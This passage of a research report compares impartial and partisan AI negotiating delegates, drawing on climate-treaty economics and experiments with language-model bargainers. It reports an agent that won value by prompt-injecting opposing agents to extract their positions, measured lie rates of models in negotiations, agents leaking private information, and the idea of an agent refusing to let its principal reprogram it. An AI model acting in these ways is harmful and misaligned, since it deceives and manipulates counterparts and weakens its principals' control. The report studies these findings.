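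In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 sale negotiations among five leading models, each knowing only its own price limit. Even the strongest left some of the possible gains from trade unrealized. The best performer opened with extreme offers and then conceded in measured steps, and it had both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. The most accommodating model had the lowest of both when it was the buyer. These models were not impartial delegates, and differences other than their willingness to concede may explain the result, but it is a reason not to assume that quick concessions will at least produce more deals.

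Less evidence exists on models that combine other parties' preferences, such as the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that it generates candidate statements from participants' written opinions, predicts how each participant would rank them, and holds a simulated election. Participants can then criticize the winner, and the system revises it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system relies on sincere opinions and that an extreme opinion might have more influence than others, much as the upstream state's report of 1 moved the mean. Other participants' criticism may correct some of this. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) found that language models helped simulated groups reach compromises faster, but left strategic misreporting to future work.

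*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that each served several users at once. Fixed rules set the users' priorities, so the models did not have to decide how much weight each person's welfare deserved. But leading models often failed to follow these priorities consistently when users' goals conflicted, and they disclosed more private information as conversations went on. If a delegate persuaded both states to reveal their true values, then told the upstream state the most that the downstream state would pay for water, the upstream state could demand that price and take the entire gain.

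## Public goods: when one side's generosity lets others do less

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they help provide it. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are an example, since a country that cuts nothing still gains from other countries' cuts. A partisan country can therefore take advantage of an impartial delegate's generosity without threats or lies, by doing less once the delegate does more.

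*Leakage* is the amount by which others cut their contributions when one party raises its own. If one country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and the rest of the world then emits 4 million tonnes more than it would have, the leakage rate is 40% and the total falls by only 6 million tonnes. Other governments may relax their policies because each further tonne does less damage when total emissions are lower. Production may also move to countries with looser rules.

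Hahn and Ritz (2014), in *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision*, report that most estimates of leakage from rich countries' climate policies fall between 5% and 40%, with many below 20%. Estimates for single industries such as cement and steel often exceed 50% but rarely 100%. Many of the economy-wide figures come from simulations of trade and production, so they are only indirect evidence of how other governments would respond to a generous delegate.

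Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied what happens when one of two countries cuts its emissions further than its own costs and benefits justify, perhaps to set a good example. If the countries choose their emissions separately, the other responds by cutting less. Total emissions still fall, but by less than the unilateral cut. If the country commits to its cut before the two negotiate, total emissions can even rise, because the commitment changes what each side would get if the talks failed, and so changes the terms they agree on. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for an environmental group to push its government into a unilateral cut.

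### When an early cut persuades others

In Hoel's model, other countries learn nothing new about the problem from a cut. Urs Steiner Brandt, an economist at the University of Southern Denmark, argued that an early cut can help if others learn something new from it.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) models a country that discovers its cost of cutting emissions is low, when costs are similar everywhere. Announcing the discovery will not convince other countries, because the country would like them to cut more whether or not the announcement is true. A deep cut is more convincing, since it would be too expensive if costs were high. Other countries then learn that their own costs are low too, and cut more.

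If countries' costs are unrelated, the incentive reverses. A country then wants its costs to seem high, so that others expect it to do little and make up the shortfall. Even when costs are related, the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from others. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

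*Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) applies the same idea to a country that privately knows how badly pollution hurts it. Countries first choose their emissions separately and then negotiate a treaty. If the others believe that this country suffers heavy damage, the treaty requires deeper cuts from everyone, including that country. The country gains from this belief if the others' extra cuts are worth more to it than its own extra cuts cost.

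A country with low damages might therefore pretend that its damages are high. To prevent this, the high-damage country must cut emissions so deeply before the talks that a low-damage country would not gain by copying it. Brandt and Nannerup show that such a cut exists if the high-damage country would gain sufficiently more from a stricter treaty than a low-damage country would. When the signal works, total emissions fall, contrary to Hoel's pessimistic result.

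This depends on a treaty that responds to what countries believe and that everyone obeys. If a country would lose more from its own stricter target than it would gain from the others' cuts, it would prefer to seem unharmed and might pollute more before the talks. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2010) find that countries' attempts to improve their position before a delayed negotiation lead to high emissions even after they reach an agreement.

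An impartial delegate may find it harder than a partisan to signal that its own country faces high damages. A deep cut in emissions is good evidence of high damages only if a country with low damages would not make it, and an impartial delegate might make it anyway for the sake of other countries. A counterpart that knows the delegate's objective could reasonably attribute the cut to generosity and reduce its own effort, as Hoel predicted.

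### Why a welfare maximizer holds back

Hahn and Ritz ask how generous a country should be if it truly cares about others and knows that they will respond. Each country's objective is

(1 − θ) × own welfare + θ × global welfare

With two countries, this is the same as a country's own welfare plus θ times the other country's welfare, so θ is the altruism weight used throughout. Each country first chooses how altruistically it will behave, which may differ from how altruistic it really is. The countries then observe each other's choices and decide how much to contribute.

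In our worked example, two countries cut their emissions by a total of *X*. Each gains 10*X* − *X*²/2 and pays *x*²/2 for its own cut *x*. A partisan delegate keeps cutting until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit to its own country, so *x* = 10 − *X*. An impartial delegate counts the benefit to both countries, so *x* = 2(10 − *X*). If a delegate gives the other country's benefit a weight θ between 0 and 1, *x* = (1 + θ)(10 − *X*).

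Suppose country B always sends a partisan, except in the last row, where both delegates are impartial:

| Country A's delegate | A's cut | B's cut | A's welfare | B's welfare | Global welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan (θ = 0) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 38.89 | 38.89 | 77.78 |
| Partly partisan (θ = 0.5) | 4.29 | 2.86 | 36.73 | 41.84 | 78.57 |
| Impartial (θ = 1) | 5.00 | 2.50 | 34.38 | 43.75 | 78.13 |
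| Impartial, and B's is too | 4.00 | 4.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 80.00 |

When A replaces its partisan with an impartial delegate, A cuts 1.67 more and B cuts 0.83 less, so the leakage rate against a partisan is 50%. Global welfare still rises from 77.8 to 78.1, but a delegate that gives B's welfare half weight raises it to 78.6, the most that any fixed weight can achieve against B's partisan.

A has only made a concession compared with sending a partisan, since global welfare is higher. But compared with sending the partly partisan delegate, the result is exploitation, because B gains 1.9 while global welfare falls by about 0.4. B's delegate acted as it would have against anyone, cutting until further cuts no longer benefited its own country.

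Holding back helps because the impartial delegate's last units of effort add almost nothing to global welfare. It chose a cut of 5 because that maximizes the total if B cuts 2.5, and near a maximum, a small change makes very little difference. If the delegate cut 4.8 instead and B did not respond, global welfare would fall by only 0.06. But B responds by cutting 0.1 more, which raises welfare by much more than that because B has been stopping well short of the best level for both countries. Overall, global welfare rises by about 0.2.

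This is Hahn and Ritz's *envelope argument*, named after the theorem behind it. A small step back from full impartiality directly reduces global welfare very slightly, but the other side's response, which they call "reverse leakage", raises it by more. They conclude that a country that truly wants to maximize global welfare almost always does best by acting at least somewhat selfishly. The exception is when both countries are fully impartial, because each then already contributes the right amount and neither can improve the result by holding back.

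Full impartiality is also nearly best when leakage is close to zero. This can happen if another unit is worth about the same however much others contribute, or if the other side can't easily change its contribution.

### How far to hold back

The size of the adjustment depends on leakage and on who benefits most. Hahn and Ritz's results imply a simple rule for a country that faces a partisan:

delegate's best θ = country's true θ − leakage rate × (own marginal benefit ÷ other side's marginal benefit)

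The *marginal benefit* is what one more unit of the public good is worth. If the formula gives a negative number, the best weight is zero, unless the country can commit to being even less generous than a partisan.

In the worked example, the marginal benefits are equal and leakage is 50%, so a fully impartial country should send a delegate with θ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A country whose true weight is 0.8 should send one with θ = 0.3. A country whose true weight is 0.5 or less should send a partisan delegate, even if it cares about the other country.

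Impartiality does worse if the generous country has more at stake. Suppose every cut is worth three times as much to A as before, perhaps because A has a long, low coastline. With two partisan delegates, A cuts 6 and B cuts 2, and global welfare is 172.0. If A's delegate is impartial, A cuts 6.67 and B cuts 1.67, and global welfare falls to 170.8. A loses 2.4 and B gains 1.2 compared with the partisan case, so B has now exploited the impartial delegate even by that standard.

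Total emissions still fall in this case, but the cuts become more expensive. When both sides are partisan, A's next unit of cuts costs 6 and B's costs 2, so A's extra cuts replace cheaper ones by B. As in the earlier bargaining examples, an impartial mandate is most likely to lower global welfare when the side with more to gain adopts it.

The rule changes if the other country is also somewhat altruistic and chooses its delegate strategically. Hahn and Ritz work through a case with the same 50% leakage rate, equal benefits, and true weights of 100% for the first country and about 46% (6/13) for the second. In that case, the first country should behave as if its weight were 50% and the second as if its weight were zero. Someone who saw only the second country's policy would wrongly conclude that it cared nothing for others, so selfish conduct is weak evidence of selfish aims when leakage is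 high.

Altruism on both sides can even increase leakage. In the worked example, an impartial delegate cuts two thirds of a unit less when its counterpart cuts one unit more, while a partisan cuts half a unit less. Both cut less because further cuts have become less valuable, but the impartial delegate responds more because it counts the lost value to both countries. A high leakage rate is therefore not always a sign of selfishness. In the example, global welfare is highest when both delegates are impartial.

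Hahn and Ritz find that holding back is still worthwhile under several changes to the model. If there are many countries, one that is less than fully impartial is enough to make holding back worthwhile for the others. The result also holds if a country contributes partly because giving feels good. If one country's investment makes clean technology cheaper for everyone, its generosity helps others more, but the country also loses more when they cut back. Full impartiality, or even greater generosity, generally becomes best again only if this effect is strong enough to make others contribute more in response.

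### Sending a partly partisan delegate

These results give an impartial principal another reason to delegate strategically, in this case by sending a partly partisan delegate. In the worked example, a government that cares equally about both countries maximizes global welfare by instructing its delegate to give the other country half weight. Hahn and Ritz suggest that voters could do the same by electing politicians who favor the national interest more than they do. Similarly, a parent who wants to help with a child's homework four days a week might hire a tutor for two days and not help on the others.

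Three conditions have to hold. The other side must know the delegate's objective, the principal must be unable to change that objective at the last moment, and the delegate must be able to act before the other side has finished contributing.

If a delegate's instructions are hidden, its government has an incentive to misreport them. Suppose country A announces that its delegate has θ = 0.5, and B responds by cutting 2.86. A could then raise global welfare from 78.6 to 78.9 by secretly telling its delegate to be fully impartial, which would lead the delegate to cut 4.76. But if B expects this, it will cut only 2.5, A's delegate will cut 5, and global welfare will fall back to 78.1. The announcement therefore achieves nothing unless B can verify the delegate's instructions.

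*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) examines whether a principal can gain an advantage from a contract that its opponent cannot see. It cannot if everyone knows that the principal could write a contract that fully controls the agent's conduct and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. If these conditions fail, a hidden contract may matter, because the opponent can expect the agent to act differently from its principal. An AI delegate that followed instructions reliably and did not need payment would probably come closer to meeting Katz's conditions than most human agents do. Its principal would then have more need to show its instructions to the other side.

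Showing the instructions once isn't enough if the principal can rewrite them. A government could publish its delegate's instructions, wait for B to commit to a cut of 2.86, and then replace them. B would therefore have as much reason to doubt published instructions as secret ones. This could be a particular problem with AI delegates because a principal may be able to change a prompt in seconds. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that people might try to reprogram an agent's preferences, and raises the question of whether the agent would allow it. An agent that refused would make a more credible commitment, but its principal would have less control over it.

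Hahn and Ritz require only that the other side know how the delegate will behave, not what the principal really wants. They consider this plausible for climate policy, where governments can see one another's policies and the debate is public. It is less plausible in a private negotiation between two firms.

The order of moves can undo the benefit as well. Suppose B chooses its cut first, knowing that A's delegate will respond. If the delegate is impartial, B cuts only 1 and A cuts 6, for a global welfare of 72.5. Global welfare is higher with a partisan delegate, at 74.0, because B cuts 2 and A cuts 4. The rotten kid theorem doesn't apply here, because A has no payments to adjust.

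The other side may choose its delegate strategically too. Habla and Winkler studied countries that choose between domestic and international markets for emissions permits, which let polluters buy and sell the right to emit. Principals represent themselves when markets are domestic, but choose agents who care less about environmental damage than they do when the market is international. This makes linking the markets less attractive. Similarly, an impartial principal that chooses its delegate to suit its current counterpart may face a different counterpart once the rules change.

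### Altruism in climate coalitions

Countries can also limit leakage by agreeing on emissions. Economists often model climate treaties as a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose emissions to maximize their combined welfare, while each outsider chooses its own emissions. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the standard versions of this game without altruism, stable coalitions are usually small or achieve little.

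van der Pol, Weikard and van Ierland (2012), in *Can altruism stabilise international climate agreements?*, added altruism to the first stage. When a country decides whether to join, it gives some weight to the effect on others. When countries choose emissions, they behave as they would without altruism. The study used a numerical model of regions with different costs and benefits. A limited degree of altruism was enough to stabilize the *grand coalition*, which includes every country. When countries could not compensate one another, this happened at a weight of about 0.4.

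The conclusion is nearly the opposite in a later model, where altruism also governs emissions. All countries are identical and have the same altruism weight. If coalition members and outsiders choose their emissions at the same time, no coalition of more than two countries is stable, and altruism can make even a two-country coalition unstable. In an example with 100 countries, this happens at a weight of about 0.33. If the coalition chooses first, altruism can make it slightly larger, but never larger than six countries. The members then cut their own emissions less, because they expect altruistic outsiders to make up some of the difference.

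The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens when a country leaves the coalition. In the model by van der Pol and colleagues, the country starts polluting as a partisan would, and the remaining members stop taking its welfare into account. Leaving therefore does a lot of harm, so an altruistic country stays to prevent it. If altruism also governs emissions, the country and everyone else will still restrain their emissions after it leaves. Leaving then does less harm, so the country has less reason to stay. In small coalitions, this second effect is stronger.

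The difference comes from which decisions altruism affects. When the same identical countries are altruistic only in deciding whether to join, the grand coalition again becomes stable once the weight is high enough. With at least 12 countries, the threshold lies between 3/7 and 4/7. *How Important Are IEAs for Mitigation* (2024) finds a similar conflict in a model of international environmental agreements (IEAs) where governments partly consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Moral concern about membership tends to enlarge the coalition, while moral concern about emissions tends to shrink it.

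When countries are altruistic both in deciding whether to join and in choosing their emissions, they cut more on their own, so global welfare is higher than with no altruism even though the coalition is smaller. If every country were fully impartial, each would choose the best emissions level without a treaty. But at intermediate weights, altruism only in the decision to join can raise welfare more. In the 100-country example, altruism in both decisions gives higher global welfare only when the weight is below about 0.14. Above that, altruism only in joining produces a much larger coalition, which adds more to welfare than the extra restraint would.

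Inequality aversion also helps mainly by leading outsiders to do more. *International Environmental Agreements under Other-regarding Preferences* (Glaus and Winkler, 2026) studies countries that dislike being better off than others (guilt) or worse off (envy). Coalition members with these feelings cut emissions less than they would without them, while outsiders cut more. Stable coalitions can be larger, but usually only modestly. In a numerical example, inequality aversion still made the shortage of emissions cuts much less severe, mostly because outsiders cut more.

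These coalition models all assume that concern for others is widespread, so they do not directly show what one impartial delegate would achieve among partisans. Hahn and Ritz's model is closer to that case. The coalition models suggest that the outcome depends on which decisions a delegate controls. A delegate that decides only whether to join a treaty, while a partisan ministry sets emissions, resembles a country in the model by van der Pol and colleagues. If the delegate also sets emissions, it would limit them even outside the treaty, so its threat to leave is less serious and its counterparts have less reason to offer good terms.

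The effect of strategic delegation can also depend on which decisions the delegates control. In Spycher and Winkler's (2020) coalition model, when delegates control only part of the process, strategic delegation cancels any gain in coalition size from making the treaty less ambitious. The countries can reach the best outcome by their principals' own standards if delegates decide both membership and emissions.

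A small departure from impartiality could also help hold a coalition together. If members care slightly more about one another than about outsiders, a country that leaves loses that extra consideration. In the model where altruism governs both decisions, this can stabilize the grand coalition. With 100 countries, a difference of less than 0.03 between the weights on members and outsiders can be enough if climate damages are low. Once every country has joined, none receives the lower weight.

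## Experiments on whether cooperative language models are exploited

Models of bargaining and climate treaties give each delegate an exact altruism weight, but language models have no such number. Training gives them cooperative habits, but one that gives too much away may be generous or just bad at bargaining. Most experiments on this question use agents that cooperate while serving one side, rather than agents that serve everyone.

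### An attacker among disarmed players

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy to reward peace. In the original game, seven players command military units on a map of Europe, and the first to capture 18 supply centers wins. The new version ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each year, a player earns points equal to the number of centers it controls minus the number of units it keeps, so six centers and two units earn four points. Everyone can score well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to attack.

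Mukobi and colleagues prompted six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to play ten-year games in which they could exchange messages before moving. When copies of the same model played together, GPT-4 achieved the highest Nash welfare (the product of the players' points). Many of the others did no better than a player that moved at random.

The researchers then gave one or two seats to an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units left, then switched to a program trained with reinforcement learning to capture territory in the original game. Once it held enough centers, or when two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected its points.

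Even a single exploiter gained by taking advantage of the others. The language models left centers undefended, kept disarming beside aggressive neighbors and failed to organize a joint defense. Mukobi and colleagues call the models' messages "extremely dovish and credulous", because they went on attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had attacked. The size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain, since the researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters.

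The models lacked a credible response to attack. Mukobi and colleagues prove that, on a simplified map with at least six players, early disarmament can be stable if the other players retaliate against anyone who breaks the peace. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points, but it depends more on retaliation because it leaves more time for someone to rearm.

These agents were instructed to maximize their own points, so they were not impartial delegates. The experiment shows that cooperative habits can make a model bad at pursuing a selfish goal. An impartial player might resist even less, because resisting can lower the combined score. Suppose two neighbors have five centers each and no units, so each earns 5 points a year. If one builds two units and captures four of the other's centers, it earns 7 points and its neighbor earns 1. The total falls from 10 to 8 because each unit subtracts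 a point. If the neighbor had also built two units and kept all its centers, each would earn 3 points, for a total of 6.

A player that maximized the total for that year would therefore let itself be invaded. It would have a reason to resist if doing so made the attacker disarm in later years, or if its goal were Nash welfare, which is 7 after the invasion and 9 in the armed standoff.

### Generous offers that may not be altruistic

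Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied generosity in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers the responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Human proposers typically offer 40–50%. Araujo and Uhlig asked six models for offers on sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a human or another AI. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder:

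| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The two models that offered more than half on average were also the smallest of those whose size is public, which suggests that their generosity may partly reflect a lack of skill. Their explanations also suggest this. Across the models, generous offers were often explained as a way to reduce the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised one proposer to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder to make sure it accepted, although Mistral itself would have accepted 47% on average. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not reveal what produced an offer.

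A few explanations sounded more impartial. In one, DeepSeek proposed an equal split to "maximize the total utility for both parties", though even that explanation appealed to both sides' incentive to accept.

Generosity also depended on whom the model represented. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, the larger Llama model offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. Tests in which a model has no principal could therefore overstate how much it would concede as a delegate.

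If a dollar is worth the same to both sides, even a 90% offer only moves money to the responder and leaves the total unchanged, as long as the responder accepts. If an offer is too low, the responder may reject it, leaving both sides with nothing. When DeepSeek advised a person facing an AI, its offers were below the minimum that DeepSeek itself would have accepted as a responder. A generous proposer can therefore be better for global welfare than a greedy one in this game. Each negotiation consists of one offer and one reply, so the game does not show whether a counterpart would learn to exploit that generosity.

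*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper, tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games. Each game has a calculable Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The paper compares the models' results with this equilibrium and also tests the models against rational opponents and adversarial ones that try to take advantage of them. The models conceded too much, gave way to strategic pressure and were swayed by arbitrary starting figures. They often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

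An impartial delegate should sometimes depart from equilibrium, though. In the earlier example, an impartial delegate raised global welfare by cutting emissions more than a partisan would have. A test that measured only its own side's payoff would count this as exploitation. An inefficient deal is a failure even by impartial standards, because both sides could have done better.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) helps explain why models reach such deals. The agents it tested worked out early and accurately what the counterpart valued, but did not reliably use this to make better trades. Opening offers strongly influenced the final terms. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An impartial delegate could likewise identify what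 both sides need and still settle near the partisan's opening figure.

### Kind personas and greedy parties

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found that prosocial agents were among the least exploited in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*. The researchers gave four small open models 20 personas, including a student who refuses to take advantage of anyone and a car salesman who thinks mainly of profit. Each agent played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, the players talked and then chose at the same time whether to split or steal. Each got 3 points if both split and 1 if both stole. If only one stole, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

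Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Personas built around trust, altruism or duty were the least likely to exploit or be exploited. The self-interested and analytical personas exploited their counterparts most often, and their counterparts were also slightly more likely to steal from them.

This is not good evidence that kindness protects an agent from an exploiter. GPT-4.1 mini had no instructions about when to split or steal and mostly cooperated. Two of the four agent models also split in every round of most sessions, so the personas had little room to affect their choices. Leon and colleagues recommend giving the counterpart fixed strategies in future, including a competitive one.

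Like the delegate that restrained its water use in the drought example, an impartial agent that considered each round separately would keep splitting even if its counterpart always stole. Over 15 rounds, the counterpart would get 75 points and the agent none. If the prospect of retaliation had persuaded the counterpart to split, they would together have got 90.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, set accommodating agents against greedy ones in a game from the time of GPT-4. Six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport, including the company proposing it, a party that provides the budget, and groups that would benefit or suffer from it. Each party has secret scores for the possible terms and a minimum total score that it will accept. A deal needs the support of at least five parties, including the company and the funder.

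The accommodating agents, as formally modeled, are close to impartial delegates. Abdelnabi and colleagues model each agent as choosing the deal with the highest weighted sum of everyone's scores, giving its own score no more weight than anyone else's, and rejecting any deal below its own minimum. In this report's terms, its altruism weight is at least 1 and it respects its principal's participation constraint. But the prompts omitted this formula. They instructed agents to aim for a balanced deal and accommodate other parties, and the agents had to guess the others' scores.

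When all six parties were accommodating, GPT-4 with the best prompts reached a valid final deal in 81% of games and a unanimous one in 33%. Other games included either a greedy agent, which tried to maximize its own score while still seeking a deal, or a saboteur, which tried to make the talks fail by promoting terms that would isolate one party. The accommodating agents sometimes changed their behavior in ways that rewarded the greedy agent's demands, and a saboteur could build a coalition against its target. GPT-4 also had more difficulty reaching agreement in these games, so accommodating agents risked worse terms or no deal.

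*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, covers a wider range of models in different games. It reports more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. More capable models increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker counterparts. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Differences in capability had more stable effects in treaty bargaining than in dividing items or setting a shared budget, so the structure of a negotiation may offer some protection. These results do not show whether newer accommodating agents would resist the greedy party in the airport game.

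### Skill compared with instructions to bargain hard

An agent may lose to a partisan because it cares about the other side or because it is less capable. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence for distinguishing these causes. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who gave instructions in an interview beforehand and could not intervene later. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three other versions for research, and in two of the four, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

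Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. The employees barely noticed them, giving Opus deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

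Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. One employee asked for a friendly agent that would help coworkers explore new hobbies, while another wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because those sellers had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect on sale prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to make a sale.

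The evidence on skill is stronger than the evidence on instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the employees chose their own instructions, and the market was small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies do affect their agents' performance. The experiment also did not compare friendly agents with agents that valued the other side's gains, and a friendly Claude could still refuse to lower its price.

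Other studies also find that capability matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied the model. More capable models realized more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable. In one example, an agent committed its buyer to a $900 iPhone although the buyer had hoped to spend $500. A delegate can therefore accept a deal that is worse for its principal than no deal, even if it isn't altruistic.

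Better bargaining can increase the two sides' joint welfare or just move money from one side to the other. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models as sellers. With the two largest models (12 billion and 31 billion parameters) and the standard learning rate, buyers lost 88% and 93% as much as sellers gained, and joint welfare did not detectably change. With triple the learning rate, buyers lost only 55% and 48% as much as sellers gained, and joint welfare rose. A partisan that becomes better at bargaining may therefore take more from an impartial delegate without increasing joint welfare.

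*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between claiming value and creating it. GPT-5 negotiated with business students at the end of a negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gains over 68 deals. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took an average of 53.8% over 40 deals, but their lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

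In another job negotiation, pairs of students scored 0.874 on a normalized measure of joint gains. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800. Claude's score rose to 0.903 with prompts that made each agent track the other side's perspective and plan its next steps. The agents still represented opposing sides, so understanding the counterpart can increase joint gains without changing whose interests an agent serves.

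Lie rates also varied widely. Zhu, Cui and colleagues measured rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied at a rate of 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share. This advantage from lying is a particular concern for a delegate that relies on the other side's account of its needs. In a scheduling experiment, Smith and colleagues found that deception worked better on models than coercion did.

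Models with better reputations tended to get a smaller share of the gains. An advantage of 0.1 in reputation score, roughly the gap between the best and worst models, was associated with a share about 2.3 percentage points smaller. GPT-5 was an exception, as it had one of the best reputations and was also the strongest bargainer on price.

### Warmth and dominance

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents were based on GPT-4o mini, so they differed in their instructions but not in their model. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 negotiations for the published study, but the results below come from an earlier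 analysis of about 120,000.

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). The two ratings are separate, so an agent can be both friendly and demanding.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where trading one issue against another could benefit both sides, warm agents also earned more points for themselves and created more joint value. But among completed deals, they earned fewer points. Dominant agents earned more in completed deals but created less joint value.

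An invented example shows how a warm agent can concede more and still gain more overall. If it takes 45% of the gains in each deal and closes 80% of its negotiations, it averages 36% of the possible gains. A colder agent that takes 55% but closes only 60% averages 33%. The warm agent also does more for global welfare, because 80% of the possible deals go ahead instead of 60%.

These results look inconsistent with Project Deal, where instructions seemed to matter little, but two differences between the experiments could explain this. The competitors had five days to refine their final prompts, while Anthropic's employees gave instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes. The competition was also far larger, so it could detect smaller effects. It still does not prove that warmth caused the higher rate of agreement, since people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that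 were better in other ways.

The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, the practice of placing commands in a message for the model reading it to follow. It used these commands to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4% on how counterparts rated the experience. Neither a friendly manner nor an impartial objective protects against this method, so delegates with either also need technical safeguards.

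The best all-round agent was prompted to analyze both sides' priorities, set a walk-away price and choose a strategy before negotiating. Its prompt also included safeguards to keep this analysis from its counterpart. The agent closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, the 93rd for its own share and the 97th for counterparts' satisfaction. Good preparation evidently let it concede some terms without giving up the rest.

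### When a delegate also helps people who do not use it

A delegate that works for one person can still benefit the others. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person had private values for the colors and earned a bonus for increasing the value of their own chips. They played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could use or decline on each turn. As an advisor, the model recommended moves. As a coach, it commented on the player's own plan, and as a delegate, it acted without asking for approval.

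Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the maximum joint gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. The advisor and coach made little difference. The difference for the delegate was significant before correction for the three comparisons (*p* = 0.03), but not after (*p* = 0.10).

About half of the estimated benefit went to people who did not use the delegate to make offers. They gained 21.8% of the group maximum on average, compared with 20.1% for those who did and 17.9% for people in groups without AI. This is weak evidence, because the improvement for non-users was not significant after correction and people chose whether to use the delegate.

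The offers suggest how non-users could have gained. People tend to propose small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. The delegate proposed larger, less even trades that exploited differences in what people valued. In accepted trades, the delegate's side gained slightly less on average than other proposers did, but the recipients gained more. When people had an advisor instead, they often changed or ignored its suggestions, and many of these valuable offers were never made. Yet 44% preferred the advisor for future games, compared with 19% who preferred the delegate.

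Agents can achieve a high joint gain without being generous. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which introduced this kind of chip game, statistical agents achieved up to 80% of the maximum joint gain by making highly self-interested offers that others often rejected. Language models achieved 62%. A rejected offer did little harm because the players could continue trading. It would do more harm in the ultimatum game, where one refusal destroys the entire gain.

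### The missing test of an impartial delegate

The cooperative agents in these experiments had quite different instructions:

| Study | Instruction to the cooperative agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Mukobi and colleagues | Maximize your own points | An exploiter that attacks once others disarm |
| Leon and colleagues | Play a character, such as a generous or loyal person | GPT-4.1 mini with no set strategy |
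| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Seek a balanced deal and accommodate others, but keep to your own minimum | Greedy or sabotaging parties |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Negotiate for one side, in some cases warmly | Other competitors' agents |
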